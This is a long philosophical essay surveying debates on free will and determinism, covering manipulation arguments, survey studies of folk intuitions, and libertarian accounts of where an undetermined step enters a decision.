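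Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, objects that it is also true that the scientists determined Plum's choice, so we shouldn't ignore it. This seems right, because a fact can be useless to someone deciding what to do and still matter to someone judging him later. Moore also compares Plum to a man in a laboratory whom a scientist has caused to hallucinate a beach. That comparison is less convincing, because the man is wrong about where he is, whereas Plum is right that he is weighing reasons and that his decision depends on them.

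Moore then offers a new series of cases. In the first, a scientist uses a device on Plum's arm to make it rise and pull a trigger. In the next, she stimulates the nerve cells that control the arm. In later cases she moves further back into his brain, one neuron at a time, until she produces selfish reasoning, a desire to kill White and approval of that desire. Plum clearly isn't responsible at the start, and it seems odd that moving back by one neuron could ever make him responsible.

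But Maria Sekatskaya describes a series of cases that supports the opposite conclusion. In the first, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and Plum kills him. In the second, a neuroscientist pretends to be the colleague and tells Plum the same thing. In later cases the neuroscientist makes him hallucinate the conversation, gives him a false memory of it, and finally produces the desire directly. If Plum is responsible in the first case, it is hard to say in which case he stops being responsible.

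Both series end with something like Pereboom's Case 1 but lead to opposite verdicts, so the small steps can't settle which verdict is right. Moore's series also gradually changes something important, because Plum's own judgement has nothing to do with the killing at first but does by the end. Moore tries to settle the question with a rule that people aren't responsible if forces beyond their control completely cause them to act. Compatibilists reject that rule, so they have no reason to accept his verdict.

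Compatibilists can also say that manipulation reduces responsibility without removing it. According to De Marco and Cyr, Todd argued in 2011 that even this is a problem for compatibilists. If Diana's plan makes Ernie less blameworthy, and Bert is no different from Ernie, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Some philosophers have replied that compatibilists can accept this conclusion, because people would still be responsible to some degree.

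### Would an undetermined step help Ernie?

In another of Todd's stories, Diana wants Ernie to be torn between lying and telling the truth, to be free to do either, and to lie. Thirty years later, Ernie is agonizing over his decision and Diana is completely relaxed. Todd asks why she isn't worried, if the decision is really up to Ernie. She can't see the future, and is certain only because she put in place causes that guarantee the lie. Todd concludes that Ernie isn't free to tell the truth, because giving him that freedom would have meant risking that he would use it. It matters that Ernie is torn, since someone might know that his partner will order vanilla ice cream without thinking that she isn't free to order chocolate.

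A compatibilist can answer that someone can be free to do something even if there is no chance that they will do it. Diana says this in the story, and Todd thinks it sounds like a trick. Whether readers agree with Todd probably depends on what they already thought about the consequence argument. But a risk for Diana isn't enough to make Ernie free, since she would be just as nervous if a coin toss were going to decide whether he lied.

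If there were an undetermined step, Diana could no longer guarantee the outcome, but that wouldn't necessarily make a manipulated person responsible, just as a 0.1 chance of keeping the wallet didn't make the rewired Maya responsible. De Marco and Cyr adapt a more detailed example from Mele. Paru is a very kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators replace her values overnight with a killer's. The next day, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter. She had the kind of alternatives incompatibilists require, yet intuitively she isn't responsible.

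Matt King used cases like this in 2013 to challenge libertarians who rely on manipulation arguments. According to De Marco and Cyr, he thinks these libertarians must explain why the victim isn't responsible in either the determined or the undetermined version. If the reason is something special about manipulation, it doesn't apply to ordinary determined people. If the reason is that determined people aren't the source of what they do, while some undetermined people are, the libertarian is assuming what compatibilists deny. Taylor Cyr replied to King in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016). The undetermined cases could also be taken to support those who doubt that anyone is responsible, a conclusion De Marco and Cyr trace to King and Cyr, among others.

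But Paru's case depends on the sudden replacement of her values. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case, which Cyr published in 2020, in which someone designs an undetermined person from the start. They think it is hard to describe such a person who meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not to be responsible. So a libertarian can reasonably say that an undetermined step would help Ernie even though it doesn't help Paru.

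An illustration with invented numbers shows what Diana would lose. Suppose that each person she designs has a 0.7 chance of keeping the money in a wallet, and nothing settles in advance whether he will. She makes ten such people, whose choices are independent of one another. The chance that none of them keeps the money is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about six in a million. So the chance that at least one keeps it is

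1 − 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.999994,

which is over 99.999 per cent. If Diana only needs somebody to keep the money, she can relax.

She has much less control over each person. Each still has a 0.7 chance of keeping the money, however many others she makes, and the chance that all ten keep it is only about 0.03. A shopkeeper can likewise be almost certain that at least one of the next thousand customers will steal something, without making anyone steal. So a designer's plan can be almost certain to succeed even though nobody who carries it out was certain to do so.

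This doesn't show that the ten people are free. Diana still gave them their motives, and she chose to make the probability 0.7 when she could have made it 0.1. She could also have made a single Ernie with a 0.999999 chance of keeping the money. His choice would be undetermined, but she would have even less reason to worry than with the group of ten. An incompatibilist who thinks this Ernie could be free but a fully determined one could not has to explain why a one-in-a-million chance of choosing otherwise matters so much. A lower probability doesn't by itself give a person more control, as Beebee's thief with a coin in her head illustrates.

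## Do people ordinarily think that a determined choice is unfree?

Many arguments about free will depend on reactions that philosophers expect their readers to share. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible for killing Ms White, and Frankfurt expects them to agree that Jones is responsible for lying. Defenders of the origination argument often support its opening claim about what freedom requires by saying that people ordinarily believe it. Kane, for example, wrote in 1999 that "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists". Compatibilists usually say that common sense supports their own view.

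Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, pointed out that philosophers who made claims about what people ordinarily think mostly relied on their own reactions. They also argued that incompatibilists need popular support more than compatibilists do. Incompatibilists think free will requires undetermined events in the right place, and they need a reason for adding this requirement. One reason would be that people already think free will requires this. Otherwise, it is hard to present incompatibilism as an improvement on the ordinary idea of free will, since it only makes that idea harder to satisfy. Incompatibilists can still appeal to the consequence argument, but that also relies on principles, such as Beta, that are supposed to seem obvious.

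### Jeremy, Jill and the adopted twins

Nahmias and his colleagues surveyed students at Florida State University who had never taken a college philosophy course. They avoided the word "determinism", because earlier surveys had shown that many people either didn't know it or thought it meant the opposite of free will. Instead, each student read one of three kinds of story:

- A supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth, it deduces exactly when he will rob a bank, and he robs it on schedule. In other versions he saves a child or goes jogging.
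- A universe starts over again and again from the same conditions, with the same laws. Every time, Jill decides to steal a necklace.
- In a world where genes and environment completely cause people's beliefs and values, two families adopt identical twins. Selfish parents bring up Fred to value money above all else, and kind parents bring up Barney to value honesty. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000 and thinks about what to do. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it, but each would have done the opposite if he had grown up in the other family.

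| What the person does | Acts of their own free will | Is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | — |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

Most students gave the compatibilist answer for each story, but not all of the stories clearly describe determinism. The first emphasizes prediction, which is different from determinism. The third says that the twins' upbringing caused their values and that their values caused their choices, but as Anscombe argued, a cause need not guarantee its effect, so a reader could suppose that Barney might still have kept the money. Jill's story is the closest to determinism in the strict sense, and it produced the lowest figure for free will, 66 per cent, which is still a clear majority.

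### Universe A

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got a very different result by asking a more general question. They told undergraduates at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so given the past, John had to decide to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that the past doesn't completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent thought that Universe B was more like ours.

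Some students then had to say whether it is possible in Universe A "for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions", and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. When a shorter story had Bill stab his family instead, 50 per cent said that he could be fully morally responsible.

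Nichols and Knobe suggested that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but that emotion can override it when they hear about a terrible crime. In a second experiment, set in a determined universe, 64 per cent of participants held a man fully responsible for sexually assaulting a stranger, while only 23 per cent held a man fully responsible for cheating on his taxes.

Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, review the later evidence, which mostly counts against this explanation. People with a form of dementia that dulls their emotions still gave compatibilist answers about particular crimes. A meta-analysis found that emotion had a fairly small effect across 30 studies that varied how upsetting the story was. Anger also can't explain why 79 per cent of the Florida students thought that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will.

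People do answer general and particular questions differently, though, as other researchers have repeatedly found. Between 63 and 75 per cent of participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia gave the incompatibilist answer to the general question. Perhaps people find it easier to say that nobody in an imaginary universe is responsible than to excuse a particular man who murdered his children.

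### Lacking alternatives and lacking a source

Most of these studies don't show whether people who see determinism as a threat are worried about alternatives or about the source of an action. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, tried to separate the two in a survey of 5,268 people in 20 countries. About half read a version of Bill's story. The others read a story like Frankfurt's, in which scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain and will make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill Adam.

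The researchers think neither murderer had alternatives, but only Bill's act traces back to the beginning of the universe. Eighty-two per cent of participants said that Martin acted freely, compared with 47 per cent for Bill. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Martin an average of 5.0 for control and Bill 3.3. They still tended to blame Bill, giving him 4.7 for blame and Martin 5.9, so many people seem willing to blame someone they think didn't act freely.

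This suggests that being the source of an action matters more to most people than having alternatives. But the two stories also differ in other ways. For example, Adam was having an affair with Martin's wife, while Bill's victims had done nothing to him. And some participants may have thought that Martin had an alternative, as some philosophers think Jones does.

The pattern also wasn't universal, as participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia blamed the two men about equally. The researchers suggest that people in Asia more often explain behaviour by a person's situation, so the origins of Bill's motives stand out less. In every region, people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were less likely to say that Bill acted freely, but the correlation was weak (about −0.16 overall).

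A more serious problem is that 31 per cent of those who read Bill's story failed a basic question about it. They said that earlier events had not brought about the murder, although the story said that earlier events brought about everything. Hannikainen and colleagues left these people out of their main analysis, but the remaining participants may still have misunderstood the story in ways that one question couldn't detect.

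### Do a determined person's thoughts make a difference?

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray think that many apparent incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism. They asked people whether, in a determined universe, what a person decides, wants or believes has any effect on what she does. Someone who says no thinks that determinism *bypasses* the mind. Like the fatalist, they are mistaken, because a determined decision still affects what happens. Compatibilists agree that a person would be unfree if her thoughts had no effect on what she did.

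In a study by Nahmias and Murray, the more people made this mistake, the less free will and responsibility they attributed to anyone in a determined universe, with a very strong correlation of about −0.73. David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied that people might instead first conclude that nobody in Universe A is free, and then say for that reason that decisions there have no effect. *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) tested the original explanation by rewording the stories to make it clear that determinism doesn't bypass the mind. With the new wording, fewer people made the mistake about the general case, and more attributed free will and responsibility. This is good evidence that bypassing explains some incompatibilist answers, though probably not all.

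In the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) objects to rewording the stories until people stop giving the strange answers. People who say that a determined person's actions wouldn't depend on her beliefs also say that a determined computer's output *would* depend on its data and code. So they seem to understand that the inner workings of a determined thing can affect what it does, but to think human action is different. They also think that someone in a determined universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one.

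If Knobe is right, many people are extreme incompatibilists. This doesn't much help philosophers like Kane, who accept that a determined person could be free from addiction. People who think determinism would make it impossible to resist ice cream are rejecting something nearly every philosopher on either side believes.

### Putting chance back into the story

Compatibilist answers can also come from misunderstanding the story. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked people who had read about Jeremy what the chances were that he would do something different from what the computer predicted. The correct answer is zero. Of those who read about a particular person like Jeremy, 79 per cent gave a compatibilist answer about free will, but only 27 per cent gave that answer and also put the chance at zero. So about two-thirds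 of the compatibilist answers came from people who apparently thought the story left something to chance.

Some of them may just have doubted that any computer could be perfect, but the result is still a problem for counting all of the 79 per cent as compatibilists. But this mistake doesn't explain why people are more lenient when asked a general question than when asked about particular criminals, because it was *more* common when the question was general.

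Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murray (2023), in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, tested people who had already passed a standard comprehension question about Universe A. Among those checked for adding chance to that universe, 67 per cent agreed with at least one statement that implied it. Among those checked for bypassing, 98 per cent agreed with at least one statement implying that a person's mind makes no difference to what they do. Sam Murray, in a comment on Knobe's post, reports that some people agree both that a person will do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to. He suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, in which case surveys can't measure what they think about it.

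Knobe's explanation is that the same person can feel pulled both ways, which he argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026) is true of many old philosophical problems. A nearly even split, like the one over whether Bill acted freely, might mean that half of people find Bill free and half don't, or that most people feel some pull in each direction and have to pick an answer. Knobe admits that the evidence for the second possibility is indirect. His most detailed example is about whether someone has broken a rule, such as a woman who quietly sings to herself in a town that bans music at night to stop loud parties. In a study of similar cases, most participants sided with the wording of a rule on some occasions and with its purpose on others.

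### Who passes the stricter tests?

The obvious remedy is to check people for both mistakes and look only at those who make neither. Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono, in *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, tried this with 999 Japanese adults in February 2023. A video they made to explain determinism didn't significantly increase the number who passed. Only 1.1 per cent rejected all eight mistaken statements. About 22 per cent had average scores that leaned towards the correct answer on both mistakes, and these people tended to say that Takashi, who poisons his wife in a determined universe, acts of his own free will and deserves blame.

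The test behind this apparent support for compatibilism isn't neutral. Agreeing that it isn't up to Takashi whether he kills his wife is supposed to reveal bypassing, but van Inwagen, who understands determinism perfectly well, would agree with that. Agreeing that Takashi has the ability to change his mind is supposed to reveal added chance, but Lewis could agree with that. If these answers count as mistakes, the test may remove people for their views about free will, and not only for misunderstanding the story.

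The Japanese study also found that wanting Takashi to face blame and punishment was by far the best predictor of holding him responsible. All the factors together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but only 14 per cent when this one was left out. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, had suggested that people favour compatibilism when they want to keep holding others responsible. The Japanese result fits that suggestion but is weak evidence for it, since "I want Takashi to be morally blamed" means almost the same as "Takashi is morally blameworthy".

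*What Does "Free Will" Mean?* (Vonasch, Danielson and Mele, 2025) reports a more recent survey that avoids the topic of determinism. The paper responds to the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who holds that free will requires neurons to be completely uninfluenced by earlier factors outside our control. Of 197 Americans, 92 per cent agreed that people can choose films of their own free will without having complete control over their tastes. Eighty-seven per cent thought that people who booked a trip to Hawaii after seeing an advert had free will, but only 18 per cent said this of a man when a drug forced him to keep someone else's $20.

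So most people don't think a free choice has to be completely unaffected by outside influences, but neither does Kane. The advert in the survey made people only 3 per cent more likely to book the trip, so their choices could still have included an undetermined step.

### Free will or "free will"?

Most philosophers favour compatibilism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 59 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. The last group can include both impossibilists and people who think that determinism is true and rules out free will, so the survey doesn't give a total for incompatibilists. Its respondents are more likely than the Utah students to have heard the arguments, so their answers are better evidence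 of what people conclude after thinking about free will than of how it first strikes them.

These results show how people use the words "free will", but they can also help establish what the debate is about. Vonasch and his colleagues agree with Sapolsky that nobody has what he calls "free will", but they deny that this is what other people mean by it. If Sapolsky means something different, he hasn't shown that people lack what they thought they had. The same objection would apply to incompatibilists if hardly anyone thought free will required an undetermined step.

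But a survey can't show that anyone *deserves* blame. For centuries many people called whales fish, and a survey would have shown how they used the word, but not whether whales are closely related to cod. Similarly, if everyone agreed to call Maya's determined choice free, Caruso could accept that usage and still ask whether she deserves credit for it. Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what seems obvious to most people. Anyone who defends the first premise of the origination argument by saying that nearly everyone accepts it has to explain why most of the Florida students thought Barney returned the wallet of his own free will.

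The ordinary idea of free will might also depend on what the world is like. The philosopher Andrew Latham defends a view of this kind in a new book, which Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, describes as the first sustained analysis of the idea that our concept of free will is "a conditional one". For example, people might think that free will requires undetermined choices if human beings make such choices, but that ordinary deliberation is enough if they don't. If so, there would be no simple answer to whether people are natural compatibilists. Most of the Utah students believed that human decisions are undetermined, but the description of Universe B doesn't specify how. In that universe, the past doesn't completely cause Mary's decision to have French fries, but the undetermined step could come while she is thinking about lunch or at the moment she decides.

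## Where could an undetermined step enter a decision?

A decision like Maya's has a long history. Over the years she forms a character. Then she finds the wallet, thoughts come to mind, she weighs them and decides, and her hand moves. Anyone who thinks free will needs an undetermined step has to say where in this history that step belongs.

An undetermined step does not make a choice free if it settles only the details of carrying it out. Dennett gives several examples in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978). In one, a woman answers easy questions on a machine, and once a minute the decay of some radium settles whether she must use its buttons or its foot pedals. Nobody can work out in advance whether her finger or her foot will move, but anyone can predict that she will say that fish swim. The chance event could also be inside her. A shopper faces several hundred identical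 cans of soup, and a random event in her brain settles which one she picks up. Dennett asks what good it does to be free to choose this can but not to choose between buying it and stealing it. Likewise, a murderer whose decision was determined is no freer if the exact path of the blow was undetermined. So the undetermined step has to come earlier, before the person has finished making up her mind.

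### Chance in what comes to mind

One proposal is that chance affects which thoughts occur to a person, who then selects among them without any further chance. Philosophers call this a two-stage model, and some trace it to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism*, James asked his audience to imagine that he walks home along Divinity Avenue, is then put back at the door with everything as it was, and this time takes Oxford Street. A determinist must believe that one of these walks was always impossible, but James doubted that anyone looking at the two could tell which. He thought the main support for determinism was a dislike of the idea of chance.

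Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, argues that James was the first to propose that chance supplies the alternatives and the person's character and desires then settle which one she takes. The lecture doesn't fit this reading very well, because both streets are already open to James when he reaches the door, and he describes the choice between them as a matter of chance. Doyle has better evidence from James's work on psychology, where James compared the growth of ideas to Darwinian evolution and held that new ideas begin as random images produced by an unstable brain. But Doyle, not James, combines the lecture and the psychology into a single model. Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models of Free Will* lists many others who have had similar ideas, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré, the philosopher Karl Popper and, in 2009, the neurogeneticist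 Martin Heisenberg.

Dennett illustrates the two stages with a doctoral student named Jones (not Frankfurt's Jones), who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and at Swarthmore, a small college. Something in her produces considerations, such as the salaries, the students and the teaching load, and which ones it produces is partly undetermined. She dismisses some as irrelevant and weighs the rest, and her weighing settles the decision. She thinks of six considerations and, based on them, phones to accept the Swarthmore job. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences could have predicted only that she would choose Swarthmore *if* she thought of just those six things. Yet either choice would have made sense afterwards, because she would have had good reasons for it.

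Dennett is a compatibilist, but he sees several advantages in this model. People usually have to decide before they can consider everything they know, so a partly random search may be an efficient way to think. Moral education can make a difference without settling everything, because it changes which thoughts are likely to occur. The model also helps explain people's sense of authorship over their decisions. A child who finds a geometry proof has created something in a way that a child who completes a long division has not, even if thousands of others have found the same proof. Dennett quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them.

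He then admits that, embarrassingly, Jones doesn't need an undetermined step to search efficiently, for her education to matter or to be as inventive. When programmers want random numbers, they normally use a deterministic process whose results have no pattern. Jones would get the same benefits if her thoughts depended in some equally patternless way on what she had eaten for breakfast, because the benefits all come from the variety of her thoughts.

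Alfred Mele's version of the model gives libertarians a different reason to want one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele distinguishes two kinds of control:

- *Proximal control* is a matter of how directly a person's own judgement produces her decision and her action. It is compatible with determinism.
- *Ultimate control* requires that at no time before the decision do events and states wholly outside the person suffice to cause it.

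Undetermined thoughts can give Jones ultimate control, but her breakfast can't, because under determinism it has sufficient causes from before her birth. Undetermined thoughts also reduce her proximal control very little. Mele allows chance to affect only whether certain beliefs come to mind, and these are beliefs that she would not control in this way even if determinism were true. Once they have come to mind, her judgement can determine her decision, and her decision can determine what she does.

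But anyone who became an incompatibilist because of the consequence argument will have trouble accepting Mele's view. By the rule Beta 2, Maya had no choice about returning the wallet when the only undetermined event was whether a phone would ring. The same reasoning applies if the undetermined event is instead whether a memory comes to her unbidden. It isn't up to her whether the memory comes, or that she returns the wallet if it does. Mele's view seems to require rejecting this kind of reasoning, and the encyclopedia entry asks what reason is then left for being an incompatibilist. One possible answer is the origination argument, since the memory, unlike the phone, is part of Maya's mind. That difference doesn't matter to Beta 2, but it might matter to whether she is the source of what she does.

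"The element of randomness doesn't make us random," Doyle says of his model in Harvard Magazine's *Philosopher and scientist Robert O. Doyle has a new model of free will* (2012); it only gives us possibilities. He accepts, however, that a person's character and desires don't always narrow these possibilities to one. In Information Philosopher's *The Standard Argument Against Free Will*, he writes that if nothing important is at stake, the person can in effect flip a coin and still take responsibility for the result. If the choice is a serious moral one, he follows Robert Kane and gives the credit to the person's effort. So Doyle too puts an undetermined step in the choice itself for some of the most difficult choices people make.

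### Chance in the choice itself

Kane agrees that chance is no help to someone who has already reached a conclusion. His essay *Free Will* describes Jane, who thinks carefully about where to go on holiday and comes to favour Hawaii over Colorado. If exactly the same thoughts could have led her to choose Colorado, she would have reason to wonder what had gone wrong. Kane therefore looks for undetermined choices in people who are torn. Levy (2023), in *On Three Arguments Against Metaphysical Libertarianism*, also thinks an undetermined step fits best when someone is deliberating between competing reasons, because their conscious self then seems most involved in settling what happens next.

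Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. Her conscience tells her to stop and call for help, but her ambition tells her that she can't miss the meeting. He suggests that an inner conflict of this kind stirs up chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in single neurons. Here is how he thinks her choice might come about:

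1. One network of neurons processes her reasons for stopping, and another processes her reasons for going on.
2. The networks are connected, so activity in each one interferes with the other. This interference is partly undetermined.
3. Whichever network first reaches a certain level of activity overcomes the interference from the other, and its reaching that level *is* her choice.

It is undetermined which network finishes first, but not whether she has both sets of reasons or is trying to act on both. Whichever choice she makes, she makes it on purpose and for her own reasons.

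Kane argues that chance need not take away responsibility when someone succeeds at what they are trying to do. In his example, a man arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass table to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves could have made him fail. If the table breaks, it would be a poor excuse for him to say that chance did it.

That man has only one aim, though, while the businesswoman has two. In an earlier version of the theory, Kane described a single effort to resist temptation. This works if she stops to help, but if she goes on to her meeting, she has failed at the only thing she was trying to do. So since 1999 he has said that she makes two efforts at once, one for each choice. Whichever choice she makes, she will then have done something she was trying to do.

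Kane also uses the two efforts to explain how a self-forming action differs from a random muscle twitch. He holds that ultimate responsibility applies to motives as well as causes. If Maya's motives are already set on one course when she acts, she is ultimately responsible for the act only if she is partly responsible for how they were set. This requirement again leads back to earlier actions, and the regress can stop only at an action whose motives were not already set. The businesswoman sets her own will by choosing, because her choice makes one set of reasons prevail over the other. She could have chosen either option willingly, intentionally and for a reason, whereas the assassin whose arm twitches can only miss his target by accident.

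This account has several problems. People often try to decide *whether* to do something, but it isn't clear how trying to decide *to stop* would differ from simply deciding to stop. It also seems irrational to try to make two choices when you obviously can't make both. Kane points out that the brain processes many things in parallel. That makes it easier to believe that two networks could be at work, but it doesn't show that a sensible woman could be aiming at both results.

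A deeper problem is that the businesswoman's efforts can help make her choice free only if the efforts are free too, just as the man is responsible for breaking the table partly because he was free when he tried to break it. Kane says we are responsible for our efforts because they reflect a character we formed through earlier free choices, and because we endorse the choice that results. But a young child making a first self-forming choice has no earlier ones to rely on, and endorsing a choice after making it can't be what made it free.

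A libertarian could leave out the double effort. In the encyclopedia's example, Elena thinks her reasons for one option are stronger and decides on it. Her reasons cause this decision but do not guarantee it. Until she decides, there is a chance that she will decide on the other option, for the reasons she thinks are weaker. This account is simpler than Kane's and, according to the encyclopedia entry, may be no more vulnerable to the objection that her choice is a matter of luck.

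### Chance in the making of character

An undetermined step could also come years before the decision it helps to explain, as in Kane's account of Luther. The person's character determines the later choice, but how they came to have that character was undetermined. Kane compares this to Aristotle's view that a man whose wicked character makes him act badly must at some time have been responsible for forming that character.

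This proposal allows reliably good people to be free. Wally never thought of keeping the wallet he found. If every free choice had to be undetermined, becoming so honest would have made him less free, which seems wrong.

Laura Ekstrom once put the undetermined step in the formation of a preference, before the decision. According to the encyclopedia entry, a *preference* in her sense is a desire that someone forms by critically examining what she thinks is good. The thoughts in this examination cause the preference without guaranteeing it, but the preference can then determine the decision. Ekstrom thought that a person *is* her preferences, the beliefs she holds on reflection and her ability to form both. So when Maya's preference for honesty determines what she does, Maya herself determines it, and she could have prevented it by not forming that preference. Ekstrom has since criticized this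 account and now puts the undetermined step in the production of the free action itself.

Character could also change the odds of a choice without settling it. Mele suggests that Elena may be responsible for how likely she is to go against her better judgement if her own past actions gave her the traits that make it likely.

### Three Mayas

An invented example can separate the effect of where the undetermined step occurs from the effect of how likely each outcome is. Three versions of Maya each have a 0.7 chance of one day returning a wallet, given the state of the world at her birth and the laws of nature. In each version's life, one undetermined event settles whether she returns it, and everything else relevant follows inevitably.

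- *Musing Maya* has a 0.7 chance of remembering, as she holds the wallet, how her brother cried when he lost his wages. If she remembers, she takes this into account, decides that the owner matters more than the money and returns the wallet. If she doesn't remember, she keeps it.
- *Torn Maya* thinks about the owner and about the money and can't settle which matters more. There is a 0.7 chance that she chooses to return the wallet and a 0.3 chance that she chooses to keep it.
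- *Settled Maya* undergoes some event at fifteen that has a 0.7 chance of making her care more about other people than about money. If it does, she will return the wallet years later. If it doesn't, she will keep it.

Out of a thousand of each, about 700 would return the wallet, so nobody could tell the three apart by counting wallets. But if all three do return it, the chance that they would do so was different at different times:

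| | At birth | At sixteen | On finding the wallet | After weighing her thoughts, just before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musing Maya | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Torn Maya | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Settled Maya | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The libertarian who regards people as entirely part of nature demanded that the break in the chain of causes come after the person's birth, and that chance not come between her deliberation and her act. All three Mayas meet the first demand, since nothing before they were born settled what they would do.

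Musing Maya also meets the second. She remembers her brother while she is still deliberating, and the memory's effect depends on her values. A more callous woman might have had the same memory and kept the money. But Musing Maya did not choose to remember her brother, so the one event that made the difference seems to be something that happened to her.

Whether Torn Maya meets the second demand depends on when deliberation ends. She has reached no conclusion for chance to override, but Dennett would still object, because he thinks it would be insane to hope that someone could finish weighing her options and then have chance "flip the coin before action". Kane can reply that Torn Maya hasn't finished deliberating, because she makes one set of reasons prevail only by choosing.

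Settled Maya meets both demands, since her undetermined event comes fifteen years after her birth and long before she sees the wallet. But the case doesn't specify what the event was. If it was a stray chemical change in her brain, it seems no more hers than a lightning strike would have been. If it was a memory that came to her during an argument about honesty, she was in Musing Maya's position at fifteen. If it was a difficult choice about whether to own up to something, she was in Torn Maya's. Putting the step in the formation of character therefore changes when it happens, but a thought, choice or other event has the same strengths and weaknesses there as it would have later.

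If Musing Maya keeps the wallet, she might say, like Jones, that she would have acted differently if only the thought of the owner had occurred to her. Torn Maya can't say this, because she had the owner in mind and took the money anyway. Most people would probably blame Torn Maya more. A compatibilist can explain this difference without mentioning chance, even though it seems to depend on where the undetermined step occurs. If both women's choices were determined, the one who never thought of the owner would still seem less blameworthy than the one who did and didn't care enough.

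One might hope to measure the difference. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) proposes that randomness counts as free will if its physical source is inside the person, and that the amount of free will in a choice is

F = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where each pᵢ is the probability of one of the options. This is the standard measure of how much information an observer expects to gain by seeing the result. Two equally likely options give one bit, which is the most that two options can give, and a certain outcome gives zero. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give about 0.88 bits.

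The figure is the same for all three Mayas when calculated from the chances at birth. It is 0.88 bits for Torn Maya and zero for the other two when calculated just before they choose. The second calculation does reflect when the step happens, but it measures how unpredictable a person is rather than how free she is. Beebee's thief would get a full bit if the tiny coin in her head was fair. A Maya with a 0.999 chance of being honest would get about 0.01 bits, although people don't usually seem less free as their honesty becomes more dependable. The thief's coin also shows that it isn't enough for the source of the chance to be inside a person's head.

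### The person as a cause

Some libertarians conclude that putting the undetermined step in the right place is not enough to make a choice the person's own. Roderick Chisholm thought that people don't seem responsible for an act if another event caused it, or if nothing did. He proposed that the *person* causes the act, a view called agent causation, which he said needed "somewhat far-reaching assumptions about the self".

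Everybody agrees that people cause things, in the sense that the sun causes sunburn. Most philosophers think such statements are shorthand for causation by events or states, such as the sun's giving off radiation. On this view, "Maya caused her decision" means that her noticing the owner's name, her wanting to help and so on caused it. Believers in agent causation hold instead that Maya, a thing that lasts through all these events, caused her decision, and that her causing it does not consist in any event's causing it. They also hold that no earlier event determined that she would cause it. If they are right, more than one option was open to her, she settled which one she took, and her decision literally began with her.

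Agent causation has to explain how people decide for reasons. If Maya causes her decision and her thoughts about the owner do not, it is unclear how she can have decided *because* of the owner. Timothy O'Connor answers that a decision is a complex event in which the person causes herself to have an intention. On his account, Maya decides because of the owner if she already wanted to help the owner and the intention she causes is to return the wallet *in order to* satisfy that desire, even if that desire causes nothing.

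The encyclopedia entry objects with the example of lightning causing a fire in drought-dried brush. The dryness helps to explain why the lightning caused a fire, but it couldn't do that if it had no causal role and the fire merely had some feature that matched it. It would be surprising if reasons could explain decisions in a way that nothing else can explain a complex event.

Randolph Clarke proposed that a person and her reasons both cause her decision. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. His reasons for each option might cause him to choose it, but they don't guarantee that he will. It is also a law of nature that he will make either decision only if he himself causes it. If he decides to tell the truth, he and his reasons for doing so both cause the decision, so those reasons can readily explain it. Philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can combine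 like this, and whether the combination would give incompatibilists what they want.

Levy, who defends agent causation, reports another objection to it, that it doesn't explain why someone made a particular decision at a particular time. Suppose Maya decides at noon. She already existed the day before, so her existence can't explain why she decided at noon. An explanation would normally mention something that had changed, such as her noticing the owner's address. But that is an event, and O'Connor's kind of theory doesn't allow events to cause the decision. Clarke's does, so he can say that noticing the address helped cause her to decide at noon. But if her thoughts explain more of the decision, it is less clear what Maya herself adds.

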